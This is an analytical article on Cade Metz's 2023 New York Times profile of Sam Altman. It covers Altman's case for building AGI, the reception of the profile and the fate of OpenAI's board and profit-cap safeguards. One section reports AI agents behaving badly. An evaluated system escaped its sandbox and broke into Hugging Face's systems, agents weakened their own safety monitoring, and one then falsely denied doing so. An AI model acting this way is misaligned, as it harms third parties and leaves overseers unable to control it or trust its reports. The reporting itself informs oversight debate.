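# Cade Metz's 2023 New York Times profile of Sam Altman

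## What the profile reports and how it was made

*The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (Metz, 2023) is a profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Cade Metz, then a technology reporter at The New York Times, published it in the newspaper on 31 March 2023. The profile examines why Altman was building machines that he had said for years could make everyone rich but could also do terrible damage.

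Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it gained a for-profit arm and a promise of US$1 billion from Microsoft. Altman signed another contract with Microsoft, for US$10 billion, in January 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and drew 100 million users in two months, according to New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). GPT-4, a stronger model, followed about four months after ChatGPT.

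The company's goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Metz defines as "a machine that could do anything the human brain could do", a phrase he uses three times. Altman has used a less demanding definition elsewhere. According to New York Magazine, he called AGI the equivalent of a "median human" whom one could hire as a co-worker. A median human can't do most of what human brains can collectively do, so a system could meet Altman's definition and fall well short of Metz's. It isn't obvious which definition Altman has in mind when he talks about the future in the profile.

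The profile appeared in a difficult week for OpenAI. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk funded and advised, had launched an open letter calling for a pause. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), is dated 22 March, but the press took it up on the 29th, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, among them Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count has since passed 31,000. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that this review was needed now.

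Metz describes the letter in one imprecise sentence, writing that the signatories wanted companies to pause work on systems such as ChatGPT. They had asked for a pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4, and had said they did not mean AI development in general. Metz also does not mention that Musk, whom he names elsewhere as a co-founder of OpenAI, had signed the letter.

Then came Italy. On 30 March the country's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed a provisional limit on OpenAI's use of personal data, a step it cites in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The news broke on the Friday the profile appeared. The English text of the regulator's statement, in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, lists four complaints:

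- OpenAI gave people no information about the data it collected from them.
- It seemed to have no legal basis for gathering personal data in bulk to train its models.
- ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about people.
- Nothing checked the age of children using it.

Metz reports that "the Italian government" had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy and the exposure of minors to explicit material. This is roughly accurate but omits the complaint about training data, which concerned how such systems are made. The regulator offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*), and an OpenAI spokesperson said the service returned about a month after the order (quoted in ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The same regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine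 on 18 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, 2026).

### A dinner and a walk

Metz built the article mainly from two conversations nearly four years apart. The first was over dinner in San Francisco in mid-2019, when Microsoft's agreement to put US$1 billion into OpenAI was only days old. Halfway through the meal, Altman held up his iPhone to show Metz the contract. He compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, saying that it was on OpenAI's scale and had "the level of ambition we aspire to". He also paraphrased the project's leader, Robert Oppenheimer, saying "Technology happens because it is possible", and asked aloud whether he was doing something good or something really bad.

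The later conversation took place in 2023, on a walk around Altman's ranch in Napa. Metz found that Altman's message had changed little since 2019 but that his language was bolder.

The NZ Herald (2023) reprinted the full text, which has an opening and four headed parts. The opening contrasts the dinner with the arrival of ChatGPT. What sounded like science fiction in 2019 has begun to look prescient, critics are calling Altman reckless, and Altman is telling people to calm down because the hype is "totally out of control for the short term". Metz describes people who expect utopia, people who expect ruin and people who think the whole thing is overblown, and places Altman "calmly in the middle of it all". He ends the opening with the board's right to shut the technology down, which he calls an escape hatch.

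Metz uses the ranch, where Altman raises beef cattle despite being a vegetarian, to illustrate his conclusion that Altman is "a man who lives with contradictions". On the walk, Altman predicts that AI will raise living standards and solve pressing problems, though he is unsure which ones, and then worries about what an authoritarian government might do with the technology. Metz traces this mix of optimism and worry to two influences. The first is the start-up culture of the mid-2010s, which Altman helped to run as president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises new companies. The second is an online community of rationalists and effective altruists that had come to fear AI would destroy the world. Metz's central question is whether these two sides of Altman are compatible. He also reports that Altman holds no stake in OpenAI.

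The biographical part is mostly about persuasion. As a gay pupil at a school where homophobia was widespread, Altman persuaded teachers one by one to put "Safe Space" signs on their doors, which Metz treats as an early example of the skill he later used to raise billions. Altman says poker at Stanford taught him to read people and to make decisions with poor information. Metz writes that Altman is "not a coder or an engineer or an AI researcher" but the person who sets the agenda, assembles the teams and strikes the deals. Metz then describes how Altman ran into Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at a gathering of tech leaders in Idaho and negotiated the 2019 investment in person. A few years later, Altman texted his brothers that he meant to raise "10 bills" more.

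In the last part, Metz returns to the dangers of AI. He describes a selfie Altman had posted with the singer Grimes and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose warnings about AI did much to start the rationalist community. Altman thinks the effective altruists were useful in raising the alarm but exaggerate the danger. He defends releasing ChatGPT to the public in stages, forecasts a "very slow takeoff", and says he cannot imagine human intelligence becoming useless. If he is wrong, he thinks OpenAI will have captured much of the world's wealth and can hand it out, though he does not know how. The article ends with something he once told Metz, "I feel like the AGI can help with that."

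According to the standfirst under the headline, Altman "has a plan to fix it", but he gave Metz only a hope and some very large round numbers. The headline's claim that he "isn't worried" doesn't fit the text well either, because he spends a good part of the article worrying.

### Who speaks, and who doesn't

Metz portrays Altman largely through three short quotations. Kelly Sims, a partner at the venture firm Thrive Capital who had advised OpenAI's board, told Metz that in a single conversation Altman "is both sides of the debate club". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the middle position: "If you're equally upsetting both extreme sides, then you're doing something right." Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, had two guesses at why Altman would work so hard on something that wouldn't make him richer. He might already have enough money, or it might be that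 "he likes power".

Graham's second guess is the sharpest remark anyone makes in the piece, and it comes from a friend, as does nearly everything else in it. The six people Metz quotes by name are Altman, Brockman, Sims, Graham, Kevin Scott (the Microsoft technology chief with whom Altman negotiated the 2019 deal) and Georgeann Kepchar (who taught Altman computer science at school). Metz also paraphrases Altman's brother Max. He quotes nobody anonymously, which counts in the article's favour, but everyone he quotes besides Altman had taught Altman, worked with him or done business with him.

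Metz doesn't name the critics. He writes that "some critics" accuse Altman of recklessness and that "many in the field" object to the release of ChatGPT. For the open letter, he gives the number of signatories and quotes six words. He describes Yudkowsky's beard and fedora and gives a paragraph to his influence, but quotes nothing he said or wrote.

The article is good evidence of what Altman was saying and how consistently he had said it. Metz heard him express the same mixture of promise and dread in 2019, when hardly anyone outside the field was listening, and again in 2023. That counts against the suspicion that Altman began talking about danger only after ChatGPT made him famous. Metz also saw the Microsoft contract and reported that the investment was meant to help build AGI.

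The profile is much weaker evidence on whether Altman was right, or whether anyone should have trusted him. Brockman's remark is a poor argument as it stands, because a man could annoy two camps and still be wrong in ways that neither has noticed. Readers never hear from either camp, so they can't check. The article needed a named researcher who thought the release of ChatGPT was reckless and explained why, along with Altman's answer to those reasons. Metz does express some doubt about Altman. He writes that Altman's optimism "seems misplaced in today's world", and suggests that Altman expects good outcomes because his wealth has grown steadily throughout his life, with some luck. But these are asides, and nobody in the article presses Altman on them.

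### Reception

Apart from the rationalists and their friends, few people seem to have written about the article itself. Most of the coverage repeated what it reported. Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023) and Business Insider's *Sam Altman compared the scale of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project* (2023) both led with the atomic bomb, and neither got a comment from OpenAI. The full Fox headline said Altman compared AI research to the dawn of nuclear warfare. In Metz's account, he compared the scale of OpenAI with that of the Manhattan Project and, separately, shared Oppenheimer's view that what can be built will be built. Insider placed the Oppenheimer line in a 1945 speech justifying the bombs, but the NZ Herald text mentions no speech.

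The only clear verdict on Metz's profile came from a newsletter. The Profile's *The King of ChatGPT & the AI Crusader* featured it alongside a Wall Street Journal profile of Altman from the same weekend, and marked only Metz's "highly recommend". The Journal's piece, "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader" by Berber Jin and Keach Hagey, later grew into Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, according to RealClearBooks' *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025). The two rival papers portrayed Altman in nearly the same way, perhaps partly because he presented himself that way to both. He told the Journal that AI was "potentially very good, potentially very terrible", which is close to the question he had put to Metz over dinner in 2019. He probably meant it, though by 2023 he was also well practiced at saying it.

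Elizabeth Weil, who wrote the New York magazine profile that September, cited Metz by name for the Oppenheimer line but, unlike him, found critics willing to argue. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who assesses the safety of drones and nuclear plants, told her that nobody can reduce a technology's risks without first defining precisely what it can do, and that Altman stuck to generalities about annihilation. Khlaaf also asked how a company that could not stop its system from discriminating against Black people expected to stop it from destroying humanity. The tech writer Jathan Sadowski thought Altman's call for a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency was cynical, since Altman knew it would never be created. Weil also interviewed Altman's estranged sister. Many of her harshest quotations are anonymous, unlike Metz's, and some are insults that establish very little.

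The larger break came in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) gives its length as 16,000 words. Farrow and Marantz drew on more than a hundred interviews and on documents compiled by Altman's senior colleagues, including OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them describing the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". A day later, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) dismissed many of Altman's public statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thought.

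Farrow and Marantz describe much the same trait that Metz's sources had admired. Brockman told Metz that Altman finds out what matters most to a person and works out how to give it to them. In The New Yorker, former colleagues say he told people what they wanted to hear, whether or not it was true. Graham's case is the most awkward for the 2023 article. Metz writes that Altman left Y Combinator to concentrate on OpenAI after the firm's partners worried that he was spreading himself too thin. Farrow and Marantz report that partners had lost trust in him, and that Graham told colleagues Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Altman maintains that he was never fired, and Graham has said publicly that the firm only wanted him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Whichever account is right, the dispute shows the risk of relying on a mentor's on-the-record comments, as Metz's profile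 does.

The Manhattan Project comparison has lasted longer than anything else in the profile. Weil based her title on it and noted that Altman, after years of likening himself to Oppenheimer, complained that Christopher Nolan's Oppenheimer film had failed to inspire children to become physicists. Farrow and Marantz traced the comparison to 2015, when Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in an email to Musk, four years before he used it with Metz. They also found that its meaning changed with the audience, from care and international cooperation for people worried about safety to haste for American intelligence officials in 2017. Altman told those officials that China had launched its own AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. An official who looked into the claim found no evidence for it. Altman says he does not recall putting it quite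 that way.

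## Altman's case for building a technology he calls dangerous

Altman never sets out his reasoning in one place in the profile. He gives Metz pieces of it over dinner and on the walk, and Metz supplies some of the links himself. In order, the pieces make this argument:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not OpenAI does.
2. AGI will bring very large benefits.
3. People can find ways to temper its harms, which include disinformation, lost jobs, misuse by authoritarian governments and possibly the destruction of the world.
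4. Sharing the technology gradually is safer than developing it in secret and releasing it complete.
5. The takeoff, meaning the passage from today's AI to far more capable AI, will be "very slow".

Altman concludes that OpenAI should build AGI and should give the public successive versions along the way.

Altman's case for building the technology depends on its benefits outweighing its harms. If those harms might include the end of the world, the case also depends heavily on the technology being inevitable, because otherwise holding back could save people. His case for releasing early versions depends on the claim that sharing the technology gradually helps people prepare, which requires a slow takeoff. People can't use one version to prepare for the next if the next is far more capable or arrives within weeks.

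Altman's case also depends on a premise he doesn't state to Metz, that OpenAI's participation improves the outcome. Even if AGI is certain to come, one more laboratory could cause it to be built sooner and less carefully. The board's right to shut the technology down and the plan to share the wealth are safeguards in case the argument fails, but they give no reason to build it.

### Whether anyone could stop it

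"Technology happens because it is possible" is false if taken literally. Human cloning is probably possible, but nobody is known to have done it. The Manhattan Project, Altman's own example, happened because a government at war paid for it.

Altman had put the point more carefully in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he thought it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in the same email. A LessWrong user transcribed it in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and Musk quoted it in his complaint against OpenAI, which HackerNoon's *Elon Musk alleges OpenAI was a bait and switch scheme* reprints.

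In the email, Altman states the missing premise, that it matters who builds AGI first, but doesn't explain why Google would be worse. He came closer to a reason a month later, when he told Musk that the lab should use AI for "individual empowerment" because a future in which many people held the technology seemed the safest. He apparently objected to any single owner, and Google was the most likely one.

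Altman also thought governments had some power over the technology. He promised Musk that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation", and according to Musk's complaint the two men were already drafting an open letter asking the US government to regulate AI. In June, however, Altman suggested holding the letter back until the lab was under way. He would then publish it with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. That order is odd for someone who thought the technology might be very dangerous.

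The people who signed the open letter of March 2023 assumed that a pause was possible. They asked for six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree to pause. This doesn't flatly contradict the 2015 email, in which Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI for good. A person can believe that AGI will come eventually and still think that people choose how fast it comes. Altman's argument works only if the pace is also fixed, or at least if OpenAI's restraint wouldn't change it.

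There is some evidence that the pace was not fixed. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded. That is a journalist's judgement and can't be tested, but it is plausible.

The best evidence on Altman's side is Musk's behaviour. Musk signed the pause letter shortly before he incorporated his AI company, xAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the 2026 trial why he hadn't disclosed this, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. A voluntary pause was never going to hold for long if even a signatory was about to start a rival lab, but this is little evidence against a pause that governments enforce. Altman was probably right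 that no single company could prevent AGI by staying out, but he gave Metz no good reason to think that nobody could control the speed of its development.

### Benefits and harms

Altman told Metz that AI would solve pressing problems, but he was unsure which ones. *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this sort of uncertainty among the company's standard lines. It suggests that OpenAI stays vague because any specific picture of the future would upset a lot of people, and "vague hand-waving upsets fewer people". That may be unfair to Altman, since forecasting is hard, but the vagueness made the promised benefits impossible to check.

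By October 2025 he was more definite. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said that new science would be AI's most important product. His "most likely story" was that OpenAI would give everybody a cheap, easy-to-use superintelligence, and "then you all figure out how the world gets way better". He expects the benefits to come from wide use, which explains why he dislikes restrictions on access, but he leaves users the hard task of working out how to produce those benefits.

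At that point he saw only "tiny" glimmers of new science in GPT-5, the company's current model. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that eleven months later an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The claim of very large benefits is therefore better supported than it was in 2023, though a theorem is still far from the higher living standards that Altman described to Metz.

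The harms are harder to assess because Altman lists very different ones together. A society can learn from a wave of disinformation and handle the next one better, but it can't learn from its own destruction. Metz reports Altman's belief that "we can find ways" of tempering the harm, but the decision to build depends on whether people will find them in time, not only on whether they can.

Altman was more specific with Cowen, saying that most AI systems need no oversight but that an agent (a program that acts on its own) would need some if it had a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts. Cowen asked what anyone could do if the agent rented its computers in a semi-rogue country, where nobody could turn it off. "I don't know what the right answer is yet," Altman said. He suggested urgently solving the problem of humans who already work this way, because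 AI would be a worse version of it. His answer was honest, but it doesn't inspire much confidence that the danger is under control.

Altman's view on jobs shifted. In the profile, he could not imagine a world where human intelligence was useless. He later told Cowen that an AI would someday "clearly" run OpenAI much better than he did, and that AIs might mostly run one of its divisions within a "small single-digit number of years". He still saw almost no chance that people would have nothing meaningful to do, but he saw a significant probability that the social contract would have to change.

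### Gradual release and the race

*Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), published under Altman's name a month before the profile, made OpenAI's argument for gradual release at more length. It argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the good and bad of each system for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation. It also lets OpenAI learn from how people use and abuse each version before building the next.

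Critics objected that the release of ChatGPT had set off a race. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with a large rationalist readership, made a version of this argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He compared OpenAI's statement to ExxonMobil saying fine things about the climate while continuing to drill for oil. He also doubted that a safety-minded lab could stay ahead long enough to do any good, because labs that thought they were building a lead had repeatedly seen others catch up.

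Alexander and OpenAI had been having this argument almost since the company began. In December 2015, Alexander wrote an essay on whether AI should be open. The next month, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent it to Musk and warned that OpenAI's plan to give its work away could increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in capability, in which openness could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and Musk answered "Yup".

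In OpenAI's first weeks, its leading scientist accepted that the safety of sharing depends on the speed of the takeoff. By the time of ChatGPT, "sharing" had also narrowed to giving the public a chat window, while the company kept the model and its methods to itself. OpenAI said in its closing argument at the trial that it had dropped the words "open source" from its official statement of purpose in 2022 to avoid accelerating its competitors, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

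This explanation is awkward for Altman's case. If publishing code speeds up rivals, releasing a product as popular as ChatGPT probably does too, because it shows investors and large technology companies what they are missing. The race objection seems right to that extent. Metz notes that Google and Meta were already building similar systems, so OpenAI didn't create the competition, but it gave its competitors a strong reason to hurry.

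Altman had predicted the opposite effect for a different release. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board about a plan to publish a language model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. According to the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces from the Musk v. Altman evidence, Altman thought the release would discourage others from publishing equally strong models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money.

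Altman wrote the email two months before ChatGPT came out, but it concerns a small, freely available version of technology that OpenAI already had, and it doesn't show why he released ChatGPT. It does show that he saw releases as a way to hold back competitors, which he did not mention in his explanation to Metz. Other OpenAI executives saw releases this way too. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes texts from the same year in which Sutskever complained that OpenAI was not going far enough with open source "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to reach as many developers as possible, partly to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. In what appears to be the same exchange, she objected to rushing a model out, whatever the consequences, merely because Stability was about to publish one.

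Someone who believes OpenAI is the safest builder could defend all this as a safety measure, but it fits badly with the 2015 emails, where the danger was that one company would have the technology to itself.

The decision to release ChatGPT looks more improvised than Altman's argument implies. Willison quotes a February 2023 Forbes account that says OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in favour of more specialised products. It changed course in November 2022, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and tools like Stable Diffusion became popular. Altman announced ChatGPT as an "early demo". Tasha McCauley, then a director, testified that he had not told the board beforehand. She also agreed that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety review, and that Altman had not disclosed this.

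Despite all this, the argument for gradual release could still be right, and the public's response to ChatGPT supports part of it. John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, said he had not expected it to become so popular, and his colleague Sandhini Agarwal called the response a surprise to everyone. If the people who made it couldn't predict how the public would respond, more private testing would have missed a good deal. OpenAI did learn from releasing ChatGPT, but other companies learned the same things and began racing to compete.

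### Accidents before release

Altman's argument assumes that the danger begins when the public gets access. In July 2026 Fortune reported an accident that began before the public had access. During an evaluation, an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and came back with an answer. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

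Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A few days later, the company described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

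Gradual public release doesn't protect anyone from accidents like these. A company can release models to its customers slowly and still run its newest one, with tools and internet access, on its own staff's work. Hugging Face was not trying out an early version of anything. A defender of Altman could fairly say that experience with weaker public models teaches a company how agents go wrong, and that publishing the incidents is a way of sharing the risks. But both help only after something has gone wrong.

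A condition on training and internal use would help, and Altman now supports one. In a September 2026 interview, he told Fortune that OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model unless the company can make a credible case that people can control and monitor the model. OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Altman's argument to Metz was about when to release a model, and this newer commitment covers the months before release.

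### How slow is a very slow takeoff?

Metz quotes three words from Altman on this, "very slow takeoff", and doesn't ask what he meant. Altman could have meant that AGI was many years away, or that progress would come without sudden jumps, whenever AGI arrived. These claims are separate, since AGI could arrive next year through small steps or overnight in 2060.

In February 2023, Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. One reason was that the longer the world waits, the more computing power accumulates for somebody to use all at once when the right method appears. This is also an argument for moving quickly, which suited OpenAI because it wanted to do so. But Altman also told Metz that the short-term hype was out of control and that there was time to understand the technology, which newspaper readers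 would naturally have taken to mean that AGI was far off.

If that was the claim, it looks much weaker now. In September 2026, Brockman greeted OpenAI's new model Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also called it AGI. When Fortune's interviewer defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically viable work, Altman accepted the definition but said that arguing over whether a system qualifies can be pedantic. Metz's definition is much stricter, and nobody has shown that any system meets it.

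The evidence on sudden jumps is mixed. Altman said he had not expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon, though few people could have been better placed to expect it. When an unreleased system surprises even the head of the company that built it, the public has had very little time to adapt. But a surprising result isn't necessarily a sudden jump. A year earlier, Altman had told Cowen that GPT-6 might bring a leap in science like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in conversation, so he had roughly foreseen the size of the change but misjudged the date.

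The sudden jump that people in the field fear most would come from each generation of AI designing a better one faster than humans could. Altman described such a loop in Conversations with Tyler in October 2025. He said AI might already be helping researchers write code faster and would eventually do research itself. He thought people paid too little attention to hardware, where robots could build robots and chips could design their successors. Data centres take time to build, which would slow the loop, but better software can run on existing machines immediately.

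Altman may still be right that there will be no sudden jump. But a slow takeoff was meant to give society time to respond, and steady progress can be too fast for that. By September 2026, Altman himself seemed to think progress was too fast for society to respond.

### What Altman says now

That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down in improving its models. Altman backed him the same day, and Musk did so later, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Altman then named two outcomes he said the world must avoid, according to Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026). In one, humans lose control of AI. In the other, AI gives enormous power to one person, company or country. He saw a "narrow middle path" between them. He also welcomed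 a federal safety framework, according to Revell's *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026).

In October, Altman told Politico, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits and of people's freedom to use the technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that he meant hacks, scams and misuse, but not a serious loss of control. Altman said he understood the view that a single lab should hold the technology and share out the gains, but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

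Altman's views on speed have changed the most since 2023. He has not said that anyone can stop AI, and the 2015 email may still describe his opinion on that point. But supporting a slowdown makes sense only if companies and governments can choose the pace, and he now wants the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules while they compete. He is also more willing to withhold a model altogether. He seems to have moved away from his earlier hope that OpenAI would capture much of the world's wealth. Capturing that wealth is close enough to keeping the technology to oneself that he should explain the difference.

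Altman has disliked the idea of a single owner for AI since 2015, when he had Google in mind. He has also held since then that AI's large benefits justify real harm and that OpenAI should keep building it. He now makes this argument more bluntly and on behalf of "the world", although the people who lose their savings to AI-assisted scams will mostly not be the ones who profit from AI.

The bargain also depends on knowing in advance which harms are tolerable. The break-in at Hugging Face was a hack, which Altman thinks the world should tolerate, but it was also a small loss of control.

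## The four safeguards in the profile and what became of them

Metz reports four safeguards that could reassure readers in case Altman is wrong about how AGI will turn out. OpenAI's board could shut the technology down, investors could take only a limited profit, and Altman held no stake in the company. He also meant to share the money with everyone if AGI made OpenAI enormously rich.

### The right to shut the technology down

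According to Metz, OpenAI's board "reserves the right to shut the technology down at any time" in its contracts with investors such as Microsoft. The board's power came from the structure that OpenAI (2019) announced that March. The nonprofit set up a company, OpenAI LP, to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's charter ahead of their own returns, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Directors with no financial stake could therefore shut down a profitable product.

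The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but, as far as anyone outside knows, never tried to use its power to shut down a model. Former directors later testified that they acted on a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job, and he was back in five days. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". He did not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

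The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it was of little use because the company couldn't run without its staff and Microsoft was ready to employ them. An order to shut down a valuable model could meet the same resistance, although employees might well support halting a model that had frightened them. Still, any director who gave such an order against Altman's wishes would remember that most of the people who dismissed him lost their board seats.

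The episode also started OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to operate without the nonprofit's oversight, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in October 2025 they accepted a compromise. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

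The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee now holds the power closest to the old right. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Delaware secured much the same terms, which its Department of Justice set out in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

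This power is real but narrower than the one Metz described. It covers safety and security, so the committee probably couldn't use it against a model whose only harm was putting millions of people out of work. The agreement explicitly lets the committee stop releases, but the system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hadn't been released. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops its models, which may let it stop training, but the details are partly in documents that OpenAI hasn't published. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, makes this complaint in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It also regrets that Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, an exclusion that had left the nonprofit free to decide against selling it.

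When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, as OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign, thinks this badly weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Altman sits on both boards. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him at the trial whether he could fire himself, he tried to avoid answering but eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

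The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman, a critic of the deal, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Weissman overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to exert control and lost, though that defeat is hardly more reassuring.

The best sign since then is the appointment of Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and safety committee in 2026 and has no vote on the company's board. He can judge the technical evidence for himself and has no obligation to the company's shareholders. It is still unclear whether he and Kolter could block a model that Altman badly wanted to release.

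### The profit cap

Metz writes that Altman rebuilt OpenAI as a "capped-profit company", with any additional revenue going to the nonprofit. The cap limited investors' returns, not the company's revenue. For first-round investors, OpenAI set it at 100 times their investment.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore get back at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If it would have paid $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap was designed for the case where AGI made its owners extraordinarily rich, and would hardly matter otherwise.

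Metz names Microsoft as an investor with capped profits but gives no figure. Microsoft wasn't part of the first round, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap when the two companies announced their deal (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI negotiated each later cap separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the rationalist website LessWrong, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits" by then, apparently for new investors. It also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and is about six times as high after ten, so it would have done little to limit a patient investor's returns.

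The restructuring then abolished the caps. Everyone now holds ordinary shares, which can rise in value with the company without limit. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

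Before this, Not For Private Gain estimates, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity and a right to all profits above the caps. Whether it gained or lost from the change depends on how much OpenAI's owners eventually receive. Suppose, for illustration, that the capped claims added up to $1 trillion. Under the old terms, investors and employees would get nearly all of the first trillion and the nonprofit would get everything after that. A 26% share would be better for the nonprofit only until OpenAI's owners had received about $1.35 trillion in total. At $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $9 trillion under the old terms, and $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds under the new ones. OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders can't calculate the actual break-even point.

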